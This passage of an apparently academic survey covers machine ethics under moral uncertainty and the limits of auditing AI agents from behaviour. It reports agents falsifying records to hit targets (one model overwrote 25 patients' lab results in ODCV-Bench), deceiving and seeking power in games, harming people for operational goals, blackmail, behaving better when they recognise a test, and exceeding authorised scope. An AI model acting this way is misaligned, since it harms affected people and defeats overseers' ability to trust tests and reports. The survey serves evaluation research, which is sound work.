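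### Where the exchange rate comes from

Variance voting creates a common unit for comparing theories from the situations in which the agent trains. If each choice were rescaled separately, every theory would have the same gap between two options, whether one life or ten depended on the choice. The agent responds to the stakes only because $\sigma_i$ is an average over many episodes, in which $X$ ranged from 1 to 10.

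If we treat each episode as a single choice between diverting and doing nothing, which simplifies the gridworld, utilitarianism's $\sigma$ is about 2.6 and deontology's is 0.5. At equal credences, the agent then diverts the trolley once $X$ exceeds about 6. With the same theories and credences, it would divert only above 58 if $X$ had ranged from 1 to 100 in training. Adding a few large disasters to the training set therefore makes the agent less utilitarian about small ones.

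The doomsday result has the same cause. The extra action scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so neither theory favours it. But it widens the spread of utilitarian scores far more, which reduces utilitarianism's influence on the choice between the other actions. In the same simplified arithmetic, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from ten people rises from 37 to 78 per cent. A designer could delete options that every theory rejects, but this stops working if the agent gives even a tiny credence to a theory that favours doomsday.

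Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that rules that avoid comparing theories, such as variance normalisation, can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory. An invented example with equal credence in two theories shows how this can happen when the agent rescales each choice separately.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
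| First choice: *a* | 0 | 2 |
| First choice: *b* | 3 | 0 |
| First choice: *c* | −100 | 0 |
| Second choice: *d* | 2 | 0 |
| Second choice: *e* | 0 | 3 |
| Second choice: *f* | 0 | −100 |

Option *c* stretches Theory 1's scale, so the agent picks *a*. Option *f* stretches Theory 2's scale, so the agent then picks *d*. Each theory ends up with 2, although *b* and *e* would have given each of them 3. Ecoffet and Lehman's version would choose *b* and *e* because it uses one scale per theory for the whole run. That is an advantage of their method, but it also makes the method depend on which situations the run contains.

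### Rankings and extreme stakes

Some moral theories may rank acts without measuring how much better one is than another. For these theories, MacAskill proposes a weighted Borda count, which gives an act one point for each act ranked below it and multiplies the points by the agent's credence in the theory. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that this implicitly "cardinalizes" the rankings, since it treats every step down a list as equally large.

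The result of the count also depends on which acts are listed. If a theory with credence 0.6 ranks A above B and a theory with credence 0.4 ranks B above A, A wins. If C is added and both theories rank it just below B, A gets $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ points and B gets $0.6 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$, so B wins.

Theories that assign huge values cause the opposite problem. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, call an outcome fanatical when a theory with a low credence has an outsized effect on it. Suppose an agent has 99 per cent credence in a theory that values a kind lie at 100 and 1 per cent in one that values it at −1,000,000. The lie's expected choiceworthiness is $99 - 10{,}000$, so the agent never tells it. If the second theory's value is minus infinity, any credence above zero has this effect. Rescaling by variance limits the influence of a theory with extreme but finite values,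 but it also leaves that theory with almost no influence over ordinary acts, as happened to utilitarianism when doomsday was an option.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) ranks the moral theories, with ties allowed, so it needs neither credences nor a common unit for comparing them. Its example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he dies with probability 0.84. If he steals, both live with probability 0.6, exactly one dies with probability 0.3 and both die with probability 0.1. The best plan is to steal if utilitarianism ranks first, and to wait if an absolute ban on stealing ranks first.

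When theories tie, the planner minimises the probability of justified regret. Regret is justified if, by some theory's standard, another plan could have produced a better outcome and was expected to. Waiting leads to regret if Hal dies, so its probability of regret is 0.84. Stealing violates the ban in every outcome, so regret is certain, and the planner recommends waiting. This method favours absolute rules, because breaking one always counts as a regret, while utilitarian regret arises only when the outcome is bad.

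The advantage can disappear when the forbidden act is hard to carry out. In a longer version of the case, the planner ranked Hal's interests, Carla's interests and the ban equally, and still chose to try to steal. The ban added only 0.128 to the regret score, which matches the chance that Hal survives two ten-minute steps without insulin (0.4 each) and escapes arrest (0.8). The ban added so little because Hal would probably die before he could break it.

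### Who sets the credences

Ecoffet and Lehman take the credence in each moral theory as given, either from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey. They train the agent's networks under many different credences, so a designer can change them later without retraining.

The designer must also decide what counts as one theory. Suppose deontology has a credence of 0.4 and utilitarianism 0.6, each theory's budget is proportional to its credence, and a vote of size $v$ uses $v^2$ of the budget. Utilitarianism wins by $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ to $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. If the designer instead splits deontology into two variants that agree about this case, each with a credence of 0.2, their combined vote is $2\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.89$ and deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards.

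*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that people also disagree at the metanormative level. Someone who accepts the credences given to moral theories may still reject the rule for combining them, and giving credences to the rules would only require another rule to combine those.

Szabo and Modgil argue that credences from a general survey should change with the circumstances. Their firefighting robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin in a hospital under blockade. Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin only because its small computer wrongly predicts that the blockade will last. They would therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism for that one action, by a factor of 0.1 in their example.

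An agent that uses different credences for different actions can choose an act that every theory ranks lower. Suppose the insulin scores 10 under utilitarianism and 2 under deontology, the patient scores 9 and 1, and both credences start at 0.5. For the insulin only, utilitarianism's credence is cut to a tenth of its starting value, and the two credences are rescaled to add up to 1. This gives about 0.09 for utilitarianism and 0.91 for deontology, while the credences for the patient stay at 0.5. The insulin then scores 2.7 overall and the patient 5, so the agent chooses the patient.

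Szabo and Modgil see this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which one hospital has better survival rates than another for both mild and severe cases but a worse rate overall, because it treats more of the severe ones. They conclude that rules which ignore context are too limited. But the reversal also depends on where each scale starts. If we subtract 9 from both utilitarian values, which leaves the utilitarian preference unchanged, the insulin scores higher, by 1.9 to 0.5. The method therefore needs a common zero as well as a common unit. It also seems to treat the robot's doubt about the blockade as doubt about which moral theory is right, though a utilitarian can allow for the blockade when calculating the expected number of lives saved.

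### Verdicts from language models

All these methods need each theory's verdict on every action, and writing the verdicts by hand is practical only in small worlds. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, got them from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones now outperform. They prompted it to judge actions from the standpoints of consequentialism, deontology, virtue, care and social justice, and each prompt produced a degree of belief in every action. A formula combined the five sets of beliefs into a reward, which they used to fine-tune an agent that already knew its task, with a penalty for departing far from its earlier behaviour.

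The formula comes from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors. It gives less weight to sources that conflict with the rest, then combines the beliefs by Dempster's rule, which in the simplest case multiplies them and rescales the results to sum to 1. If all five standpoints give an action a belief of 0.6 against 0.4 for its only rival, the combined belief is 0.88. This increase makes sense for five independent sensors observing one fault, but five prompts to one language model are not independent. A moral theory is also not faulty just because it disagrees with the others. The formula reduces the influence of minority views, which proportional say was meant to protect.

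In one test, a robot crossed an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk, and was supposed to soothe crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. The fine-tuned robot did this almost perfectly, but one trained with a simple hand-written reward did better. The fine-tuned robot's errors came partly from the language model, whose output sometimes identified a sleeping baby, stated that waking it was wrong, and still recommended the baby's square because it was closer to the milk.

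In the other test, a car had to avoid collisions while rescuing grandmothers trapped in traffic. The fine-tuned car rescued more of them than a car trained on simulated human feedback, but it crashed more often than a car trained only to drive. When Dubey and colleagues used each standpoint alone, the car guided by the consequentialist one rescued the fewest grandmothers and mostly stayed in its lane. This is strange for a theory about producing good outcomes, and it suggests that naming a theory in a prompt does not reliably produce that theory's verdicts. Dubey and colleagues recommend the method only for routine, low-stakes tasks and have not yet compared its decisions with people's judgements.

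*MET* (2026) also leaves the rule for combining theories to the language model. Its prompt lists several approaches to moral uncertainty, including committing to the most defensible theory, maximising expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome. The model selects from this list for each situation. A designer who uses such a prompt need not defend a rule in advance, but cannot know which one the agent will apply.

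Under any voting rule, a vote is meaningful only if the model applies a theory consistently across prompts. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tests this by varying the prompt while keeping the underlying moral conflict fixed. Training may help models apply a theory more consistently. *MoralReason* used 680 ambiguous scenarios to reward models for both the decision and the reasoning that a given theory calls for, and reports that the models could then apply the theory to unfamiliar scenarios. But *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) warns that such training can make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgement, after training a model to argue from an assigned theory and letting it judge its own arguments.

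## What observed behaviour shows about an agent in use

The designer of a SPECTRA agent can find out why it forwarded a message by reading a few lines of code. Someone auditing an agent built on a language model usually has only a record of what the agent did and what happened afterwards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much even a perfect record can establish.

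### Two models behind the same behaviour

The argument assumes that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings and takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. It also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the setting where people have observed the agent. A "belief" is any probability that follows from the model, so the argument does not require the agent to have a mind. The observer knows the agent's utility and has seen the results of every available decision, including those the agent rarely takes.

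In their main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, here called the standard drug and the new drug. In the hospital where it learned, 40 per cent of patients do well on the standard drug and 60 per cent on the new one. The system then moves to patients who also take a second medicine, which holds their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of the original patients had anyway. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree with every observation from the hospital but disagree about the new patients:

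| Share of patients who do well | Standard drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| In the hospital, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure held fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure held fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model would keep prescribing the new drug, and an agent with the second would switch to the standard one. An observer cannot determine from the hospital's records which model the agent has.

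A record can rule out some decisions if the new condition was common enough in it. When the observer knows nothing else about the patient and the decision does not affect the condition, their first theorem reduces to a simple test. Let $q$ be the share of observed cases in which the condition already held. The observer can rule out the worse decision only if, in those cases, it fell short of the better one by more than

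$$\frac{1-q}{q}$$

on a utility scale from 0 to 1. If $q$ is 0.8, the shortfall has to exceed 0.25. If $q$ is 0.5 or less, the shortfall would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so even an endless record rules out nothing.

The assumptions are strong, and relaxing them makes prediction harder. In the example, the agent's preference for the new drug (the difference in expected utility) could lie between −0.4 and 0.8. If the agent's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the auditor knows only that something about blood pressure will change, any preference from −1 to 1 is possible.

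### The agent's own harm and fairness

Bellot and colleagues then ask what behaviour reveals about the harm an agent expects to do. Their "harm gap" is counterfactual harm, computed with the agent's own model instead of the true one. If each patient does either well or badly, the gap is the probability that a patient would do well under the default and badly under the agent's decision.

Let $p_0$ be the share of patients who do well under the default and $p_d$ the share who do well under the decision. The harm gap is at least the amount by which the default does better, if it does. It cannot exceed the share who do well under the default or the share who do badly under the decision:

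$$\max(0,\ p_0 - p_d) \le \text{harm gap} \le \min(p_0,\ 1 - p_d)$$

With the standard drug as the default, $p_0$ is 0.4 and $p_d$ is 0.6, so the gap lies between 0 and 0.4. As with the two treatments compared earlier, success rates alone cannot narrow the range.

The theorem as printed has a different formula, which gives the range for the probability that a patient does well under both drugs. The two formulas agree in this example. But if 90 per cent of patients did well under each drug, the printed formula would put the probability of harm at 0.8 or more, although only one patient in ten does badly under each drug. The correct range is 0 to 0.1, and the paper's proof starts from the right event.

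The lower bound is more useful to an auditor. Suppose 90 per cent of patients would do well by default and only 30 per cent do well under the agent's decision. The harm gap is then at least 0.6, whatever else the agent's model contains, so the developer could not claim that the agent expected to harm nobody. The developer could still deny that the agent was grounded, and the auditor would need separate evidence that it was.

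In the agent's model, the "fairness gap" for one group, such as women, is the utility its members would have had as members of the other group under the same decision, minus the utility they actually have. If their average utility is 0.6, the gap can be anything from −0.6 to 0.4. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so no amount of data can show that the agent's model treats the groups unequally or that it treats them nearly equally.

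The two gaps differ because an agent can give either drug to similar patients, which lets an observer compare the results, but nobody can assign a patient to the other group. The people in that group may also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

Because the fairness gap holds the decision fixed, it also misses unfairness in how the decision depends on a person's group. Suppose a bank refuses Ana a loan because of her group. If a refusal is worth the same to her in either group, the gap is zero. An auditor who can run the bank's program would learn more by submitting her application twice with only the group changed. Like Belle's test, though, this one would miss discrimination that had already lowered her credit score.

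Bellot and colleagues add that behaviour does constrain "direct discrimination", the effect of changing the group while holding everything else fixed. The constraint is weak. Suppose two equally large groups are alike in every other recorded respect, and 90 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other do well. The effect then lies between −0.2 and 0.8. Simple algebra shows that their bounds always include zero, so an auditor needs further assumptions about hidden causes, or access to more than behaviour, to detect discrimination.

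### What a good score has to do

Most auditors of language-model agents have far less information than these theorems assume. They have benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score for "moral behaviour" has construct validity to the extent that it measures moral behaviour.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this idea from the social sciences to the study of fair algorithms. They argue that many harms arise when designers treat a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing. For example, the British benefits system Universal Credit measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window. A worker paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefits.

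Running a biased test of an agent many times gives a precise result that is still biased. If you measure someone's height many times with a ruler, the small mistakes average out. But people overstate their height on dating websites, so averaging thousands of profiles would still give the wrong answer.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, lists the checks that Jacobs and Wallach recommend. Suppose the drone's engineers measure its "care" by how rarely it crosses an occupied square. The score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of care, such as inspectors' ratings, and predictive validity if drones with better scores later injure fewer people. It lacks discriminant validity if it mainly reflects something else, such as how often the drone stays at its depot. It lacks content validity if it omits part of what care means, such as keeping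 away from windows. It should also be reliable, giving similar results when nothing relevant has changed. For a language model, this means that results should stay similar when only the wording changes.

Few benchmarks meet this standard. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found widespread gaps that undermine their construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that errors compound when an agent evaluation has several automated stages.

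### Payoffs against norms

Many tests of moral competence measure only a model's stated opinions. *Position* (2026), an audit of such tests, describes the usual method as giving a model multiple-choice questions about values or dilemmas such as trolley problems, then comparing its answers with people's. This is fairly easy to do, but it does not show whether the model will act on its answers.

In 2023, Pan and colleagues built MACHIAVELLI, an early test of agents' conduct, from text adventure games. Agents score points for achievements in the story, and some of the quickest ways to earn them involve deceiving other characters, seeking power or hurting others. Agents often did these things. One language-model agent received only a list of achievements to aim for, and *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* describes a "good" version whose prompt also contained an ethical statement. The games made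 it easy to present agents with many moral choices, but they were fiction, and betraying a character in a story does not show that a player would betray a colleague.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* moved the conflict to business in 2025. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, two rival companies train language models on user data. A company that violates users' privacy while its rival respects it gets 75 per cent of the customers. Each of nine models played against a partner that always cooperated and one that always defected, in 32 combinations of conditions with five runs each. The morality score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the share of its money that it contributed. Here are six of the nine:

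| Model | Score with no moral context | Score with a moral context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | 48.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

The differences are probably a better measure of moral behaviour than the scores, because they exclude each model's general tendency to cooperate. They also change the ranking, moving Claude 3.7 Sonnet from third of the nine models to fifth.

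The score also counts cooperation with a persistent cheat as moral. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often stopped cooperating when its partner did, and the partner's behaviour influenced its score more than any other factor. Many people would call that justified, and the equality-minded agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma would defect too. A low score may come from greed or from a different view of what one owes to cheats.

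Average payoffs fell as morality scores rose, but this follows almost automatically from how the paper measures payoff. It uses a scale from the worst to the best result available in each round, given what the partner does. Full cooperation always gives the worst result and full defection the best, so the payoff and morality scores should add up to 100. They add up to 100.7 for GPT-4o-mini and 99.4 for Qwen3. The payoff score is therefore not an independent check on the morality score.

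In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) test agents on longer and more realistic work. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, gives an agent a job, a set of files, the tools to change them and a performance target that it cannot reach honestly. In one of the 40 scenarios, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database have the required laboratory result of 10.0 or less, and the other 25 have 10.5. The model MiniMax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that these 25 results were probably data-entry errors and overwrote them with lower values.

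Each scenario has two versions. The "mandated" one tells the agent to achieve the target, while the "incentivised" one only describes the target as desirable. A panel of language models read each run and gave it a severity from 0 to 5, with 3 or more counting as an intentional violation. Five of the twelve models show the range:

| Model | Runs with a violation | Incentivised | Mandated |
|---|---|---|---|
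| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Small differences in this table mean little. GPT-5.5 had 40 runs of each version, and its two rates differ by only three runs. The large differences are more convincing, and they do not simply reflect improvement from one model generation to the next. Li, Fung and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate had risen in four families and fallen in five.

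The benchmark's two summary measures can rank the same model very differently. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest violation rate, 16.2 per cent, but the third-highest average severity, 1.68. Severity scores below 3 include negligence, so it may have done many tasks carelessly without deliberately cheating. It might also have lacked the skill to cheat in some scenarios, in which case its low violation rate partly reflects limited ability.

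*ManagerBench* (2025) makes models choose between an operational goal and people's safety. It includes a useful control set in which the harmful option damages only objects. A model that refuses anything with the word "harm" in it would look safe in the main set but fail the control. Many models chose options that harmed people to advance their goals, and most handled the trade-off poorly.

It is hard to say whether these benchmarks measure the same thing. None of the nine models in the business games is among the twelve in ODCV-Bench's main results, so nobody can compare the two rankings directly.

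The evidence suggests that tests of moral judgement predict an agent's behaviour poorly. After their runs, models in ODCV-Bench often judged their own conduct to be unethical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch between judgement and conduct the "knowing-doing gap". It reports that models which score well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively as agents when goals conflict or others put pressure on them. A high score may show that a model can recognise a violation, but auditors should not use it to predict that the model will avoid committing one.

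### The same situation in other words

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* found that rewording the instructions changed the morality score by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found shifts of up to 99 points. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is an average and the second is a maximum. The average also comes from only two models in two game configurations, with output randomness set to its minimum. Libert and colleagues tested nine newer models at a setting meant to resemble ordinary use.

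Their agents each faced three situations. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions forbid it to intervene without a manager's approval, but an engineer asks it to act at once. In another, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, and in the third, whether to answer a question about data privacy or only link to the policy. Both options are meant to be defensible, so the test does not depend on a correct answer. It checks four properties:

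- Stability: the agent decides the same way when only the wording changes.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, its rate of acting may rise, fall or stay level, but may not go up and down.
- Decisiveness: it does not act in about half of identical runs.
- Pareto viability: when extra information makes everyone involved prefer one option and the authorities permit it, the agent takes that option.

Each of the three situations had five wordings and five levels of stakes. Every combination ran 100 times in its ambiguous form and 20 times in each of two forms with a clear answer, for 10,500 runs per model. A hundred runs are enough to separate the effect of wording from chance: if an agent acts half the time, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 5 points, so a 99-point difference must come from the wording. No model behaved coherently in all three situations, and coherence in one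 did not predict coherence in another.

Libert and colleagues go too far in concluding that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents. If two options are equally defensible, choosing between them inconsistently may do no harm, and people sometimes toss a coin because it is fair. An agent that tossed a coin would fail the test of decisiveness. Inconsistency matters more when one option is clearly better or when people need to know in advance what the agent will do.

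Passing the test would not make an agent moral either. An agent that always ignored leaks would be perfectly stable, monotonic and decisive, and would fail only on the fourth property. Libert and colleagues accept this, and describe coherence as a minimum requirement for alignment, not a target. Their results are good evidence for the narrower conclusion that a violation rate measured with one wording of one situation does little to predict the rate with another wording or situation. They also report that paraphrasing an older test of insider trading changed the rate of illegal trades by up to 88.7 points.

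### What a clean record supports

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent test runs without a violation. If its true violation rate were $p$, the chance of such a record would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

so the record puts the rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In other words, an agent with a higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. For larger numbers of runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

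An agent with a 1 per cent violation rate that makes 10,000 decisions a day would commit about 100 violations daily. To support the claim that the drone meets its limit of 1 injury in 10,000 flights, its engineers would need about 30,000 flights without an injury.

The word "independent" also matters. If the 300 runs are 30 repetitions of 10 situations, and the agent does the same thing every time it meets a given situation, the auditor has only 10 observations. The upper limit is then 26 per cent. Li, Fung and colleagues take this problem seriously. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but those runs were two versions of 40 scenarios, so they count scenarios and give an upper limit of 8.81 per cent. (Theirs is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is slightly stricter than the calculation above.)

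A clean record is even weaker evidence if somebody selected it. An agent with a violation rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. A developer who tries 20 such agents can expect about one of them to pass, and publishing only that agent's result would be misleading. A pass is similarly misleading when a developer keeps adjusting an agent until it passes a fixed set of tests.

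None of these calculations covers situations unlike the tested ones. Li, Fung and colleagues state that their benchmark can compare models on the same scenarios and detect changes between versions, but cannot estimate how often incidents will happen in use or certify that a model is safe. Their scenarios all involve files, typed commands and a target under pressure, and nearly half come from healthcare, so an agent that passes them could still fail in a negotiation.

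### Agents that can recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently when its situation looks like a test, for example because the company has an obviously invented name or the files contain a suspiciously convenient loophole. This could happen without any intention to deceive if training rewarded good conduct mostly in test-like situations.

Suppose an agent never commits a violation when it recognises a test and otherwise commits one in 5 per cent of runs. If it recognises every test, it never commits a violation under test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, its violation rate under test is 0.5 per cent, and it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 test runs without a violation. An auditor who saw that result would put its violation rate below 1 per cent, although its rate in use is 5 per cent.

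The theorem about blood pressure applies here too, with "no signs of a test" as the condition. Unless that condition held in more than half of the observed cases, the auditor cannot use the record to rule out any decision in real use. More tests of the same kind do not help, so the auditor has to make the tests harder to distinguish from real work or examine records of real work.

Recognising a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that treats a scenario as fiction may play the villain, as a person might in one of the MACHIAVELLI games. So an agent could behave better or worse in tests than in use, and an auditor needs data from both to find out which.

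Small cues that seem irrelevant can have large effects on an agent's behaviour. Libert and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that tested whether agents would resort to blackmail. In that experiment, calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name changed its behaviour more than removing its conflict of goals did.

### Agents outside their authorised scope

The problem became practical in 2026, when agents at several AI laboratories went beyond what their operators had authorised. The UK's AI Security Institute also found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 19 actions in total.

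About 8 per cent of the runs contained an unsanctioned action. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent range for the underlying rate is roughly 4 to 15 per cent. There was about one unsanctioned action for every six runs, but reporting the result that way, though accurate, makes the problem seem more widespread than it was. Small tests could easily miss a rate like this, since an agent that oversteps in 8 per cent of runs has a 43 per cent chance of completing ten runs without doing so.

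None of the benchmarks above specifically measures whether an agent stays within its authority. The business games measure cooperation. ODCV-Bench comes closer, since its agents have explicit limits, but it tests whether they break those limits to reach a target. The chemical-leak scenario involves acting without permission, but an agent that always acted without permission would score well on stability and decisiveness.

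How much the 2026 events count against a developer's earlier tests depends on what those tests measured. If a developer had tested only whether a model refuses harmful requests, the events reveal a gap in coverage, because an agent can overstep while carrying out a harmless request. If a developer had tested for overstepping and found none, the events would suggest that the tests were too few, too unlike real work or too easy for the model to recognise as tests. These faults need different remedies, so a developer that publishes a safety score should also state what it was meant to measure.

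### What a formal model adds to an audit

A language-model agent has no explicit welfare function or list of duties, but an auditor can still apply a formal model to its conduct from outside, as in the clinical-trial scenario. ODCV-Bench used four language models to judge whether an agent had cheated. In 96.5 per cent of runs, at least three of them agreed on whether a violation had occurred, which shows that the judgements are consistent. This agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct, because similar models may make the same mistakes.

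With a constraint, part of this work needs no judge. The hospital could require a signed correction for every change to a laboratory result, and a short program comparing the database before and after the run would find all 25 altered records. The program can also check every run in actual use, so it reports the violations that happened instead of estimating a rate from a sample. Its results don't depend on whether the agent can recognise a test.

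The agent could evade this rule by inviting ineligible patients without changing the records. A second rule, that everyone invited must have an eligible result in the original database, would detect that. People have to write such rules one at a time, and they will not foresee every way to cheat. Language-model judges are more flexible, so they make sense for conduct that the rules do not cover.

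Formal definitions also help auditors work out what they disagree about. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of it. They argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes about values, and that stating them mathematically makes them harder for the people affected to follow.

The same distinction applies to harm. Suppose one auditor says the new drug harms nobody and another says it harms 40 per cent of patients. If both use the standard drug as the default, better medical evidence could settle the disagreement. If they use different defaults, they first have to agree on which one is right.
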